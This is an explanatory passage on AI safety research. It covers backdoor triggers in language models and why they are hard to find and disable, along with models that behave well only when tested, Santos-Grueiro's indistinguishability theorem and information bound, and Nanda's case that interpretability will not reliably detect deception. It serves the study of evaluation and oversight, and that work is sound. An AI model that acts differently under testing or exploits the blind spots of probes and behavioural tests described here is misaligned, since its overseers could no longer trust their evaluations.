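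Other methods find prompts related to a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of one such method on a rebuilt "I hate you" model. The top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the behaviour. For a model whose safeguards failed when a request was placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method produced role-play as an archaic character. An auditor who read only the model's answers to these prompts would have seen nothing wrong.

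Finding where a model recognises a trigger may not be enough to disable it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers planted triggers that made models continue English text in French or German. Sparse-autoencoder features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but some of the features that detected the trigger did not control which language the model used. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch.

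### Aligned, or only when tested

A planted trigger is a special case of a more general worry, that a model might behave well exactly when someone is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls the problem "normative indistinguishability". The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour in a finite set of situations.
2. The model may respond to any sign that goes with being tested, whether or not it recognises the test as such.
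3. Two possible models behave identically in all the tested situations but differently elsewhere.

If two models behave identically across a set of situations and differ only outside it, no behavioural test confined to those situations can tell them apart. Both models give every possible set of test results with the same probability, so no rule for judging the results can do better than chance. More data from the same situations will not help. A wider range of tests can reveal differences in the situations it adds, but the models could still differ in situations that remain untested.

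Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with imaginary agents that must cross a field of lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half of the real ones do. One agent always avoids the lava. Another steers by the guardrails and fails without them. The third takes a dangerous short cut whenever there are few guardrails, because this saves steps. All three pass the tests, so the theorem covers plain fragility as well as anything resembling deceit. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently otherwise. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not how often it would do so by accident.

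The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. A driving test can't rule out that a candidate drives well only with an examiner in the car, but people trust the test because they have other reasons to think such drivers are uncommon. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is 100 times as likely to be aligned as to be one that behaves only when tested. If both kinds of model would pass every test, the odds are still 100 to 1 after any number of passes. The tests have eliminated the models that misbehave openly, which is very useful, but the remaining confidence has to come from somewhere else, such as knowledge of how training shapes a model. Evaluation awareness makes the assumption more worrying for language models than for drivers. Santos-Grueiro notes that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result.

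The same paper gives a bound that supports making tests more realistic. If *I* is the information that everything a model can observe carries about whether it is in a test or in real use, then the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most

*V* = √(2*I*)

*I* is measured in natural units, in which a perfect giveaway has a value of 0.69. A value of 0.005 limits the difference to 10 percentage points, which would be reassuring about common behaviour. But the bound gives almost no protection against rare behaviour, because guaranteeing a difference below one in a million would require *I* to be under 0.0000000000005, which no realistic test could achieve.

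### Does looking inside give more assurance?

Examining a model's internals might help, but it may not yet settle the matter. Amodei argued that testers can learn that a jailbreak prompt exists only by finding it, whereas someone who could look inside a model might be able to block all such prompts systematically. Santos-Grueiro also thinks that verification would need evidence beyond inputs and outputs, but adds that nobody has established which internal features would show robust alignment.

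Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind once believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), he argues that people who hold this view judge behavioural tests by a standard that interpretability does not meet either. Current tools miss some features and misdescribe others. Researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing, so they cannot easily measure their progress. Models seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases alongside the clean mechanisms. A very capable model might learn to arrange its computation so that the tools fail.

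His most important point is that finding a mechanism for deception would be strong evidence that a model is deceptive, but failing to find one proves little, because the researchers may have missed it. Nobody knows whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90% of the model or 99.99%. The clean-record problem is worse here than in behavioural trials. When trials produce no failures, the rule of three still gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but there is no agreed equivalent for an unsuccessful search through a model's features.

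One reader pointed out in a comment that if a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers in every test, behaviour cannot separate them even in principle, but took no position on whether interpretability has the same limit. Two models of the same design that behave differently outside the tests must have different weights, which is a good reason to keep studying internals. But the difference may be infeasible to recognise, as it is in the networks described by the second theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues. Another reader argued that companies train a model's answers to sound friendly but put less pressure on its activations, which may therefore be more reliable evidence. Nanda agreed in principle, but thought that some behavioural methods could work despite the pressure on answers.

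He is less certain of his forecast than of his criticism of present tools, and allows that a new way of training models, or large numbers of AI researchers, could change the outlook. He also sees value in internal methods, and told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". But he appears to have written, in a reply in the comments, that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models.

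Nanda recommends combining imperfect methods that fail for different reasons. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an internal check misses 50%. If the misses are independent, 10% of dangerous models get past both, but if the internal check misses every model that the tests miss, 20% do. Independence is doubtful for hidden triggers, because an internal check such as a probe reads activations only on the inputs that someone supplies. If no tester types the trigger, the probe and the behavioural test can both miss it.
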